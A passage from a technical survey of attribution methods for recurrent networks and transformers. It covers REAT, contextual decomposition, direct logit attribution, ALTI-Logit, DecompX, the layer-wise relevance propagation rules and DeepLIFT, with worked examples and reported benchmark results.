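An older method for LSTMs keeps the curve. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, calculate the amount $e_k$ of each word's input that remains in the final cell after all the forget gates. They then score word $t$ by the difference it makes to the running total:

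$$W_c\bigl(o_T\odot[\tanh(e_1+\dots+e_t)-\tanh(e_1+\dots+e_{t-1})]\bigr).$$

(Their paper writes the scores as factors of a product, and taking logarithms gives this sum.) This needs no approximation, but a word's score now depends on where the total sits on the curve after the earlier words. Two words with the same $e_k$ can get different scores if the first has already pushed the total into the flat part of the curve.

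Murdoch and Szlam also tried a version that ignores forgetting, which often marked unimportant words as important. To compare the two versions, they collected high-scoring phrases from each and built a classifier that only searches a text for those phrases. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, accuracy was 86.5% using phrases from the version with forgetting, 81.2% without forgetting, and 65.0% using phrases chosen by gradients. The LSTM itself reached 95.3%. On single sentences from film reviews, the two decompositions were about equally accurate, at 76.2% and 77.4%. These results make sense if the error from ignoring forgetting grows with the length of the text.

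### New evidence depends on earlier words

The term for a word does not isolate what that word contributes by itself. In a GRU the candidate state is

$$g_t=\tanh\bigl(A\,x_t+r_t\odot(B\,h_{t-1})+d\bigr),$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, $A$ and $B$ are weight matrices, $d$ is a bias and $r_t$ is another gate. The old state $h_{t-1}$ enters this formula directly, and it also helps to set both gates. The evidence at "dislike" will therefore differ depending on whether "not" came before it, and REAT assigns all of that evidence to "dislike". A word's term is best understood as what the network added at that word, given everything it had already processed.

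Du and colleagues offer scores for whole phrases as a remedy. For a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$, the score is

$$W_c\Bigl[\Bigl(h_r-\prod_{j=q}^{r}a_j\odot h_{q-1}\Bigr)\odot\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}a_k\Bigr].$$

A phrase's score always equals the sum of its words' scores. In the example, the first two words score $4$ and $-4.8$, and their phrase scores $10\cdot(-0.1)\cdot 0.8=-0.8$. The phrase score for "not dislike" can include the interaction between the two words only because the term for "dislike" already includes it.

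### How REAT performed

The main test in the paper uses SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Du and colleagues selected 142 texts made of two sentences joined by "but". They deleted the higher-scoring sentence and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop means the method found the sentence the network relied on more.

| Mean drop in probability | GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
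|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient × input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Naive version | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |

REAT ranks first for all three networks, and its large lead over the naive version suggests that forgetting matters. Its lead over gradient × input is much less certain. On the GRU, where the decomposition is exact, that lead is 0.010 on 142 texts. The choice of texts may also favor REAT, because the verdict in an "A but B" review usually follows B, and REAT discounts early words. The networks were small and about 81% accurate, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

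A second test used texts with both a positive and a negative adjective, 78 from SST-2 and 99 from Yelp. Du and colleagues counted how often the positive adjective got the higher score for positive sentiment. REAT ranked the two correctly in 84% to 93% of texts, depending on the network and dataset. The naive version reached 92% for the BiGRU on SST-2, where it beat REAT, but only 56% for the GRU on Yelp. A match with human judgement does not prove that the scores describe the network, since a network may use words in ways a person would not.

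One of the paper's examples is more persuasive on that point. The LSTM was 99.97% confident that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and REAT assigned the largest contribution to "terribly". Du and colleagues confirmed that this word caused the negative prediction by replacing it. With "extremely", the prediction changed to positive with 81% confidence, and with "very" it was positive with 99.5% confidence.

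### Separating a phrase from its context

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, address the interaction problem more directly. Their method, contextual decomposition, takes one phrase at a time and splits the LSTM's state at every step into two parts:

$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t.$$

The part $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. The score of the phrase is $W_c\beta_T$.

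To keep the parts separate, contextual decomposition has to split the output of each gate's nonlinear function among the pieces of its input. There are up to four pieces, which come from the current word, the phrase so far, the other words so far and the bias. The method adds the pieces in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. For example, in $\tanh(1-0.6)=0.380$, the piece 1 contributes $\tanh(1)=0.762$ if it is added first. If it is added second, it raises the output from $-0.537$ to 0.380, contributing 0.917. Its average contribution is 0.839, and the same calculation gives $-0.459$ for the piece $-0.6$. This is the averaging that defines the Shapley value, applied to one activation instead of the whole network.

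After this step every gate except the output gate is a sum, so a product of two gates multiplies out into many smaller products. Products of phrase pieces with each other or with a bias go into $\beta_t$. If any factor comes from outside the phrase, the product goes into $\gamma_t$. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve their results.

For "used to be my favorite", the other methods tested scored "favorite" as neutral or very negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. This improvement comes from assigning all interactions between a phrase and its context to the context. For any one phrase, the phrase's part and the context's part add up to the logit. But if every word is scored separately, the scores generally do not add up to the logit, because none of them includes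 the interactions between words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the method cannot give the exact effect of a word on the prediction, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is a further source of error.

### The residual stream of a transformer

A transformer has no state that moves from word to word. It keeps one vector for each token position, and every attention block and MLP block adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. At the last position $T$, after $L$ layers, it is

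$$x_T^L=x_T^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{attn}_T^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{mlp}_T^l,$$

where $x_T^0$ is the embedding of the last token. The logit of a possible next token $w$ is the product of this vector with a column $U_w$ of output weights (if one treats the scale of the final normalisation as a constant). Multiplying each term by $U_w$ therefore splits the logit into one contribution per block. This technique goes by the name of *direct logit attribution*. An attention block is itself a sum over several *heads*, which work in parallel, so the split can continue down to single heads.

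The residual stream follows the REAT rule with every retention factor equal to 1, so the difference between two successive states is exactly what a block added. A later block can still delete information by writing its negative into the stream, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The early block may then get a large positive contribution and the later one a large negative contribution, even though the two cancel.

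In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) writes the logits as two terms for any given head. The first is the head's direct contribution through the output weights, and the second comes from all the later blocks that take the head's output as part of their input. The direct logit attribution method assigns the second term to the later blocks, so a head that only supplies information to other heads can get a score near zero.

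The terms so far correspond to blocks, but attributing the output to the input requires a term for each token. Only the embedding term belongs to a single token, the last one. According to Elhage and colleagues, it can affect only which tokens tend to follow that token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They also describe a case in which the remaining terms can be split exactly by token. If a transformer has no MLP blocks and its attention weights are recorded and then held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. With MLP blocks, the function is no longer linear, and methods for full transformers differ in how they handle these blocks.

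### ALTI-Logit

The method ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, introduced, divides the attention terms and leaves the MLP terms alone. It begins with direct logit attribution. An attention block gathers a vector from every position up to $T$, multiplies each by an attention weight, and adds them. With the attention weights and normalisation factors held constant, its output is a sum over positions $j$:

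$$\text{attn}_T^l=\sum_{j\le T}T_{T,j}^l\bigl(x_j^{l-1}\bigr).$$

Here $T_{T,j}^l$ is a linear map plus a constant, and $x_j^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $j$ entering layer $l$. Multiplying each term by $U_w$ shows how much the block raised or lowered the logit by using position $j$.

A simpler method, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit, credits each amount directly to the token at position $j$. But after a few layers, the vector at a position also contains information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates, for every layer, what share $c_{i,j}$ of the vector at position $i$ came from position $j$ in the layer below. It bases this share on how close the vector from position $j$ is to the attention block's total output. The shares for each position add up to 1. Multiplying the matrices of shares from the first layer upwards gives each input token's share of each later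 vector.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the result with the prediction of "time". In one layer, the vector at position 2 contributes 10 to the logit and the vector at position 3 contributes 4. The token "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes $10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6$. Other tokens contribute the remaining 8.

The MLP terms have no such division. As Arras and colleagues summarise the method, the scores satisfy

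$$\sum_t R_t+\sum_l R^l_{\text{MLP}}=\text{logit}_w,$$

if one ignores biases and counts the embedding term with the last token. The token scores alone do not add up to the logit. The separate terms contain only what the MLP blocks write at the last position. What MLP blocks write at earlier positions becomes part of the vectors $x_j$, and ALTI-Logit divides it among the tokens whenever an attention block uses those vectors.

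The undivided terms can hide a word's influence. Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP neuron that raises the logits of singular nouns, such as "movie" over "movies", when the preceding word is "this" or "that". The neuron's effect depends on "this", but ALTI-Logit attributes it to the MLP block and none of it to "this".

ALTI-Logit is only partly a direct method. It splits the final hidden state into block outputs in one step, without passing relevance between layers, but tracing an attention block's output to the input requires token shares for every layer below. It also differs from layer-by-layer methods like LRP because the amounts in each layer do not add up to the logit, and it passes nothing back through the MLP blocks at the last position.

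*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) points out another weakness of the shares, common to all methods that multiply such matrices. Each share is a single number, but the contribution it describes is a vector. Suppose one token contributes $(2,0)$ to a vector and another contributes $(0,2)$, for a total of $(2,2)$. The two contributions are equally large, so each token gets a share of one half. If the output weights are $(5,0)$, the vector adds 10 to the logit, and each token is credited with 5, although all 10 came from the first token. The shares are the same whichever word the model predicts, so they cannot reflect which part of the vector matters for that word.

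### Carrying one vector per token through the network

DecompX avoids this loss by keeping the vectors. Modarressi and colleagues write the vector at every position $i$ in every layer as a sum with one piece per input token:

$$x_i^l=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\leftarrow k}^l.$$

At the input, each position has only one piece, the token's own embedding. The method then carries all the pieces forward through the network. An attention block is linear when its attention weights are held constant, so the method can apply it to each piece separately and add the results.

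The nonlinear function in an MLP block can't be split directly into a sum over tokens, so DecompX replaces it with a straight line through zero whose slope is the neuron's actual output divided by its actual input. If a neuron's input is $z$ and its output is $\phi(z)$, each token's piece of $z$ is multiplied by $\phi(z)/z$, and the resulting pieces add up to exactly $\phi(z)$. DecompX also divides each bias vector among the tokens, in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between that vector and each token's piece.

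The small network from the earlier sections shows the procedure, with the two inputs in the role of tokens. Take $b=-1$ and $x=(1,2)$. Before the bias, the pieces at the first hidden neuron are 1 and 2, so the first input takes a third of the bias and the second takes two thirds. This leaves $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac43$. The pieces at the second hidden neuron are 2 and $-1$. Both neurons are active, so their slopes are 1 and the pieces pass through unchanged. The output $2h_1-h_2$ then gives

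$$R=\bigl(2\cdot\tfrac23-2,\;\;2\cdot\tfrac43+1\bigr)=\bigl(-\tfrac23,\;\tfrac{11}{3}\bigr),$$

which adds up to 3. Integrated gradients gave the same scores with a zero baseline, although DecompX averages nothing along a path. Without the bias shares, the result would be $(0,5)$, which exceeds the output by 2.

Modarressi and colleagues chose to use the same slope for every piece. They mention that different slopes might describe the function more accurately, but would need more justification. A ReLU neuron that is off has a slope of zero, so a token that keeps it off gets no credit at that neuron, much as with integrated gradients. Storing the pieces also takes memory, since a text of $N$ tokens needs $N^2$ vectors in every layer. But the pieces go through the final classifier as well, so one pass gives signed scores for every class.

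DecompX defines a decomposition for every layer, so it is a layered method, though it runs forwards. Both DecompX and REAT divide the final state into one vector per word before applying the output weights, but only DecompX follows a token's information through all the positions to which attention moves it.

In tests on BERT, Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class, averaged over several masking rates. On SST-2 the fall was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI (the token-mixing part of ALTI-Logit), 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.310 for gradient × input. The comparison is uneven because only DecompX's scores have signs. ALTI scores are unsigned, and Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient scores to the length of a vector, which is also unsigned. The other three rankings therefore mix tokens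 that support the class with tokens that oppose it. Leaving the final classifier out of DecompX, which also removes its signs, reduced performance more than leaving out the MLP blocks or the biases. Some of DecompX's advantage over the other methods therefore probably comes from having signed scores.

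## How is relevance passed backwards layer by layer?

DecompX stores one vector per token at every position, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one number per neuron and a single backward pass for each logit. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that don't specify how a neuron should divide its relevance.

### Messages between neurons

The constraints apply to *messages*. The message $R_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$, one of its inputs. Messages use the same connections as the activations but travel the other way. They have to satisfy two sums:

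$$R_k=\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow k},\qquad R_i=\sum_k R_{i\leftarrow k}.$$

The first sum runs over the inputs of neuron $k$ and means that $k$ hands out exactly the relevance it has. The second runs over the neurons that $i$ feeds and defines the relevance of $i$ as everything it receives. Layer-wise conservation follows by adding up the upper layer and swapping the order of summation:

$$\sum_k R_k=\sum_k\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_i\sum_k R_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_i R_i.$$

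The output neuron starts with relevance $f(x)$, so every layer below it has the same total.

This proof doesn't use the weights or activations, which is why the constraints allow so many rules. Bach and colleagues give an example of a bad rule, which divides a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as it, so a feature that lowered a positive output appears to have raised it. Bach and colleagues also consider an extra constraint, that an input that contributes more to a neuron may not receive less of its relevance. This would fix the order of the messages but not their sizes.

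### The basic rule

The forward pass suggests what the sizes should be. Neuron $i$, with activation $a_i$, adds $a_iw_{ik}$ to the sum inside neuron $k$. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of $k$ in the same proportions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}\,R_k.$$

Without a bias, the fractions add up to 1, so the neuron passes all its relevance to its inputs. If the neuron has a bias, the denominator also includes the bias, which receives a share of the relevance. The formula does not contain the neuron's nonlinear function. That function matters only through the activation, which affects how much relevance the neuron receives from the next layer. The rule therefore works even for functions that have no derivative. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance.

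For the example network with $b=0$ and $x=(1,2)$, the hidden neurons are $h=(3,1)$ and the output is 5. The output neuron receives $2\cdot 3=6$ from $h_1$ and $-1$ from $h_2$. LRP-0 sends six messages:

| From | To | Share of the sum | Relevance to divide | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $h_1$ | $6/5$ | 5 | 6 |
| $f$ | $h_2$ | $-1/5$ | 5 | −1 |
| $h_1$ | $x_1$ | $1/3$ | 6 | 2 |
| $h_1$ | $x_2$ | $2/3$ | 6 | 4 |
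| $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $2/1$ | −1 | −2 |
| $h_2$ | $x_2$ | $-1/1$ | −1 | 1 |

The hidden relevances are $(6,-1)$. The first input receives $2-2=0$ and the second receives $4+1=5$, so the total is 5 in every layer. The sign flips in the last row because $x_2$ reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the output.

The direct methods also gave $(0,5)$ for this network, but the messages show that the zero for $x_1$ comes from two equal and opposite effects, one through each hidden neuron.

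### Small denominators and the epsilon rule

If a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, LRP-0 divides by a number close to zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and $-9.99$ to a neuron with a relevance of 1. Their sum is 0.01, so the messages are 1,000 and $-999$. These still add up to 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

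$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k,\qquad z_k=\sum_h a_hw_{hk},$$

where the sign of zero counts as positive. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two messages shrink to 90.9 and $-90.8$. They now add up to only 0.09, so more than 90% of the neuron's relevance has disappeared. This loss occurs to some degree at every neuron, and if $\varepsilon$ is very large, almost nothing reaches the input. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider the loss partly useful. It removes relevance from neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory, which makes the heatmap sparser.

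A large $\varepsilon$ also changes the relative sizes of the scores. With $\varepsilon=1$, the example network gives scores of $(0.42,\,2.92)$, which add up to 3.33. The first input no longer scores zero because $h_1$ loses a quarter of its relevance and $h_2$ loses half, so their messages to $x_1$ no longer cancel. In practice $\varepsilon$ is usually much smaller. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for a recurrent network.

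Extreme messages are also rarer than the formula suggests, at least in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 in every layer. A neuron's relevance then has its activation as a factor, so a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel usually has little relevance to divide among them. This may be why *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports identical results from LRP-0 and the epsilon rule on two image classifiers.

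### Separating support from opposition

Deep networks pose a different problem for LRP-0. Its scores closely follow the gradient, so they become noisy as gradients shatter. The alpha-beta rule addresses this by dividing relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_iw_{ik})^+}{\sum_h(a_hw_{hk})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_iw_{ik})^-}{\sum_h(a_hw_{hk})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

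The superscript $+$ sets negative values to zero, and $-$ sets positive values to zero. The fractions of each kind add up to 1 over the inputs, so the messages add up to $(\alpha-\beta)R_k=R_k$. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta=-1$ is $\beta=1$ here.) No fraction can exceed 1, so no message can exceed $\alpha$ times the neuron's relevance. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the contributions 10 and $-9.99$ now give messages of 2 and $-1$.

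A common setting is $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, which ignores negative contributions altogether. In the example network, the messages are then:

- from $f$: 5 to $h_1$ and 0 to $h_2$;
- from $h_1$: $\tfrac13\cdot 5=\tfrac53$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac23\cdot 5=\tfrac{10}{3}$ to $x_2$;
- from $h_2$: 0 to both inputs.

The input relevances are $(\tfrac53,\tfrac{10}{3})$, which again add up to 5. But $x_1$ gets a third of the total even though its two effects on the output cancel. The neuron that lowered the output no longer contributes to the explanation, and no relevance can be negative when the logit is positive.

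Keeping the negative part, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, causes a problem at neurons with no negative contributions. For $h_1$, the second fraction is $0/0$. If we treat it as zero, $h_1$ passes on twice the relevance it received, which breaks conservation. Such neurons need an exception, such as switching back to $\alpha=1$.

The rule is poorly suited to the output layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that it assumes positive activations, and a logit can be negative. Suppose a logit of $-5$ is the sum of contributions 1 and $-6$. With $\alpha=1$, the neuron that contributed 1 receives the entire $-5$, even though it is the only neuron that supported the class.

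The gamma rule is a compromise. It enlarges the positive weights by a factor of $1+\gamma$ and otherwise works like LRP-0:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_i\,(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}{\sum_h a_h\,(w_{hk}+\gamma w_{hk}^+)}\,R_k.$$

At $\gamma=0$ the gamma rule is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. If the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, a larger $\gamma$ also moves the denominator of an active neuron away from zero. With $\gamma=0.25$, the contributions 10 and $-9.99$ become 12.5 and $-9.99$, and the messages are 4.98 and $-3.98$. Unlike the epsilon rule, the gamma rule loses no relevance. However, it no longer splits relevance in the proportions of the forward pass, and the user has to choose $\gamma$.

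The example network gives a different answer under each rule:

| Rule | Hidden relevances | Input relevances | Total at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, −1) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=1$ | (5, −0.83) | (0.42, 2.92) | 3.33 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | (5.45, −0.45) | (1.21, 3.79) | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | (5, 0) | (1.67, 3.33) | 5 |

### Rules for the input and for special layers

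Pixel values can be negative after normalisation, which the alpha-beta and gamma rules do not allow for. They can also be zero, and then none of the rules so far gives the pixel any relevance. Samek and colleagues list three rules for the lowest layer.

The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule is for inputs with a known range, from $l_i$ to $h_i$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_m\left(x_mw_{mj}-l_mw_{mj}^+-h_mw_{mj}^-\right)}\,R_j.$$

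The $z^B$ rule measures a pixel's value from the lowest possible value if its weight is positive, and from the highest if its weight is negative. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance if the neuron responds to darkness, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline always assigns it zero. The $w^2$ rule is for inputs without a fixed range and distributes relevance in proportion to $w_{ij}^2$. The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share, so it shows only which region the neuron covers. Researchers use it to make heatmaps coarser.

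We can compare these rules on the neuron $h_2$, whose weights are 2 and $-0.5$, supposing that both inputs range from 0 to 4:

| Rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1 |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| $w^2$ | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the three input rules can produce a negative share, so their scores don't show that $x_2$ works against $x_1$ in this neuron. The $w^2$ and flat rules also don't use the pixel's value, so the image affects their scores only through the relevance passed back from the layer above.

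Some other layers need little extra work. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several activations, and that activation receives all the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Batch normalisation rescales activations by fixed factors once training is over, so it can be merged into the neighbouring linear layer before relevance is passed back.

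Multiplication is harder, because there is no sum to divide. In an LSTM, a gate with a value between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, giving half to each, or dividing it in proportion to the two values. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal did clearly best in earlier tests on standard LSTMs. Like REAT, this version of LRP gives a gate no relevance for letting a signal through or blocking it.

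### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used the same rule in every layer. Researchers then began to combine rules, at first because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual *composite* for image classifiers. It uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. It uses the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and the flat or $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule at the input. Samek and colleagues also recommend the gamma rule for convolutional layers.

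The argument for mixing the two main rules is that they fail in different layers. Near the output, negative contributions help distinguish classes, and noise has few layers in which to build up. Closer to the input, noise from many stacked layers makes it hard to separate the positive and negative effects of a single pixel. Favouring positive contributions there gives relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels rather than to single pixels.

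Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside the bounding box of the object. They used CaffeNet on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and the deeper VGG-16 on ImageNet. For objects that cover at most a quarter of the image, the shares were:

| Rule | CaffeNet (13 layers) | VGG-16 (21 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha=2$, flat input | 0.307 | 0.397 |
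| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| $\alpha=2$ in every layer | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| $\alpha=1$ in every layer | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Equal scores for all pixels | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The composite does best on both networks. LRP-0 does better than the alpha-beta rule on the shallower network but worse on the deeper one, which would be consistent with LRP-0's noise growing with depth. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe that the alpha-beta rule tends to mark every object in an image, which hurts its results on Pascal VOC because many of the photographs contain several objects.

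The result depends on the size of the objects, however. Over all the ImageNet images, including those that the object nearly fills, the same composite scored 0.714, compared with 0.706 for $\alpha=2$ in every layer, and three other composites scored below 0.706. The test also assumes that the classifiers rely on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object reduced the logit more. This supports the assumption on average, but some of the relevance outside the box may still be correct.

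No single composite suits every network. For a model that answers questions about images, Samek and colleagues cite tests in which $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ in every layer of the image part did better than a composite. They suggest this setting as a first choice for an unfamiliar ReLU network, since it leaves no parameter to choose. If a measure of heatmap quality is available, they also suggest trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best. The chosen heatmap then depends on the measure as well as the network.

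### A rule without division

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, want to avoid both the small denominators and the mixing of rules. Their rule replaces the denominator of LRP-0 with the number of inputs $M_k$ that the neuron has. In a fully connected layer the message is

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{1}{M_k}\,a_iw_{ik}\,R_k.$$

The rule has no parameters to tune, and division cannot make its scores blow up. For the example network, the hidden relevances are $(15,-2.5)$ and the input relevances are $(5,\,16.25)$, which add up to 21.25 instead of 5. Nyiri and Gibaru describe this as conservation up to a factor. Rescaling the scores to a total of 5 gives $(1.18,\,3.82)$.

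This property is much weaker than conservation, because any set of scores with a nonzero total can be rescaled to match the output. The factor also differs between neurons. In the example, $h_1$ passes on 1.5 times the relevance it received, while $h_2$ passes on half. The rule therefore gives extra weight to relevance that passes through strongly active neurons, and rescaling the final scores does not correct this.

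The scores may still rank pixels well. Nyiri and Gibaru trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs, then blacked out all but the 15% of input values with the highest scores. The classifier was right on 81% of the images, compared with 62% for the best other version of LRP. Each of the other versions used a single rule, so the test does not show whether the new rule beats a composite.

### DeepLIFT

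DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it propagates differences from a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ and record the difference $\Delta$ for every neuron. The contributions of any layer must add up to the difference in output, $\Delta f=f(x)-f(x')$, which is layer-wise conservation applied to differences.

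The method passes back *multipliers*. The multiplier of neuron $i$ for neuron $k$ is the contribution of $i$ to $\Delta k$ divided by $\Delta i$, so it resembles a derivative but covers a finite change. Multipliers also follow a chain rule, under which one multiplies them along each path and adds up the paths. For a weighted sum the multiplier of an input is its weight. For a nonlinear function that turns a sum $z$ into an activation $a$, the *Rescale rule* uses

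$$m=\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}.$$

Take the example network with $b=0$ and the baseline $(0,2)$, where the output is 4. There is a difference of 1 to explain. The sum in $h_1$ rises from 2 to 3, and its activation rises equally, so the multiplier is 1. The sum in $h_2$ rises from $-1$ to 1, but its activation only rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is $\tfrac12$. The multiplier from $x_1$ to the output is therefore

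$$1\cdot 1\cdot 2+2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=1.$$

The first input changed by 1 and gets a contribution of 1, while the second did not change and gets 0. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero at the input, so a gradient would miss this contribution. With the zero baseline, both multipliers are 1 and DeepLIFT gives $(0,5)$, the same result as LRP-0.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the method partly for saturated neurons. In the network $f=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is zero, so neither input appears to matter by either test. When the inputs change from the zero baseline to $(1,1)$, the sum in the hidden neuron falls from 1 to $-1$ and its activation falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is again $\tfrac12$, and each input gets half of the output.

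The Rescale rule works less well when inputs cancel inside a neuron. For example, a network can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, the ReLU outputs zero for both the input and the baseline, so its multiplier is zero and $x_1$ gets the whole score, as it does under integrated gradients. A second rule, *RevealCancel*, splits the change in the neuron's sum into a positive and a negative piece. It adds the pieces in both orders and averages the effect of each, much as contextual decomposition does. Here the positive piece, 1, changes the activation by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, for an average of $\tfrac12$. The average for the negative piece, $-3$, is $-\tfrac12$. The contributions to the output are then $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12$ for $x_2$, the same split as the Shapley value.

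RevealCancel can also assign contributions to noise, because it accounts for how a neuron would have responded without the inputs that kept it off. On artificial DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. On images of handwritten digits, RevealCancel worked better in every layer. DeepLIFT, too, therefore involves choosing rules by layer, in addition to choosing a baseline.

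### Residual connections in convolutional networks

ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, has a skip connection around each block of layers. The skip connection's output is added to the block's output, and LRP has to split the relevance of the sum between them.

Addition is a linear layer whose weights are all 1, so LRP-0 can be applied to it directly. Suppose the skip path carries 5, the block adds $-4$, and the resulting neuron has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 gives 5 to the skip path and $-4$ to the block. The two paths often have opposite signs, and ResNet50 has 16 of these additions in a row, so large messages can multiply. Nyiri and Gibaru found that the epsilon rule overflowed on ResNet50 unless $\varepsilon$ was greater than 1, and values that large produced bad heatmaps. Their own rule needs an exception for these additions. They rescale each path's scores to have the same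 total at both ends of the block, which again requires dividing by a sum that may be small.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose two ways of splitting the relevance. The symmetric version gives half to each path. The ratio-based version uses the absolute values of what the skip path, $s$, and the block, $m$, contribute:

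$$R_s=\frac{|s|}{|s|+|m|}\,R,\qquad R_m=\frac{|m|}{|s|+|m|}\,R.$$

In the example, the skip path gets $\tfrac59$ and the block gets $\tfrac49$. The split is stable and conserves relevance exactly, but it applies to two terms the same rule that Bach and colleagues gave as their example of a bad one. The block receives positive relevance even though it lowered the value from 5 to 1.

Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ResNet50 by adding pixels in order of relevance and, separately, deleting them in the same order. Their main score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during deletion. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.545 with the ratio-based split and 0.517 with the symmetric split. With either split, it scored 0.510 when it sent no relevance through skip paths that copy their input unchanged. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from the last convolutional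 layer, scored 0.371, and ordinary LRP scored 0.011.

Much of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels, which Otsuki and colleagues do because the raw scores concentrate too heavily on irrelevant spots. Without the rounding, the version that scored 0.510 dropped to 0.376, almost the same as Grad-CAM. The rounded scores no longer add up to the output, so conservation is guaranteed only for the raw heatmap, which did worse in the test.

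## What justifies the propagation rules, and where do they fail?

Conservation alone does not determine the propagation rule, and Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely on heuristic grounds. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* introduced deep Taylor decomposition as an attempt to derive the rules instead, and researchers have often cited it as the theory behind LRP. Critics have questioned both the derivation and the heatmaps produced by its best-known rule.

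### One expansion per neuron

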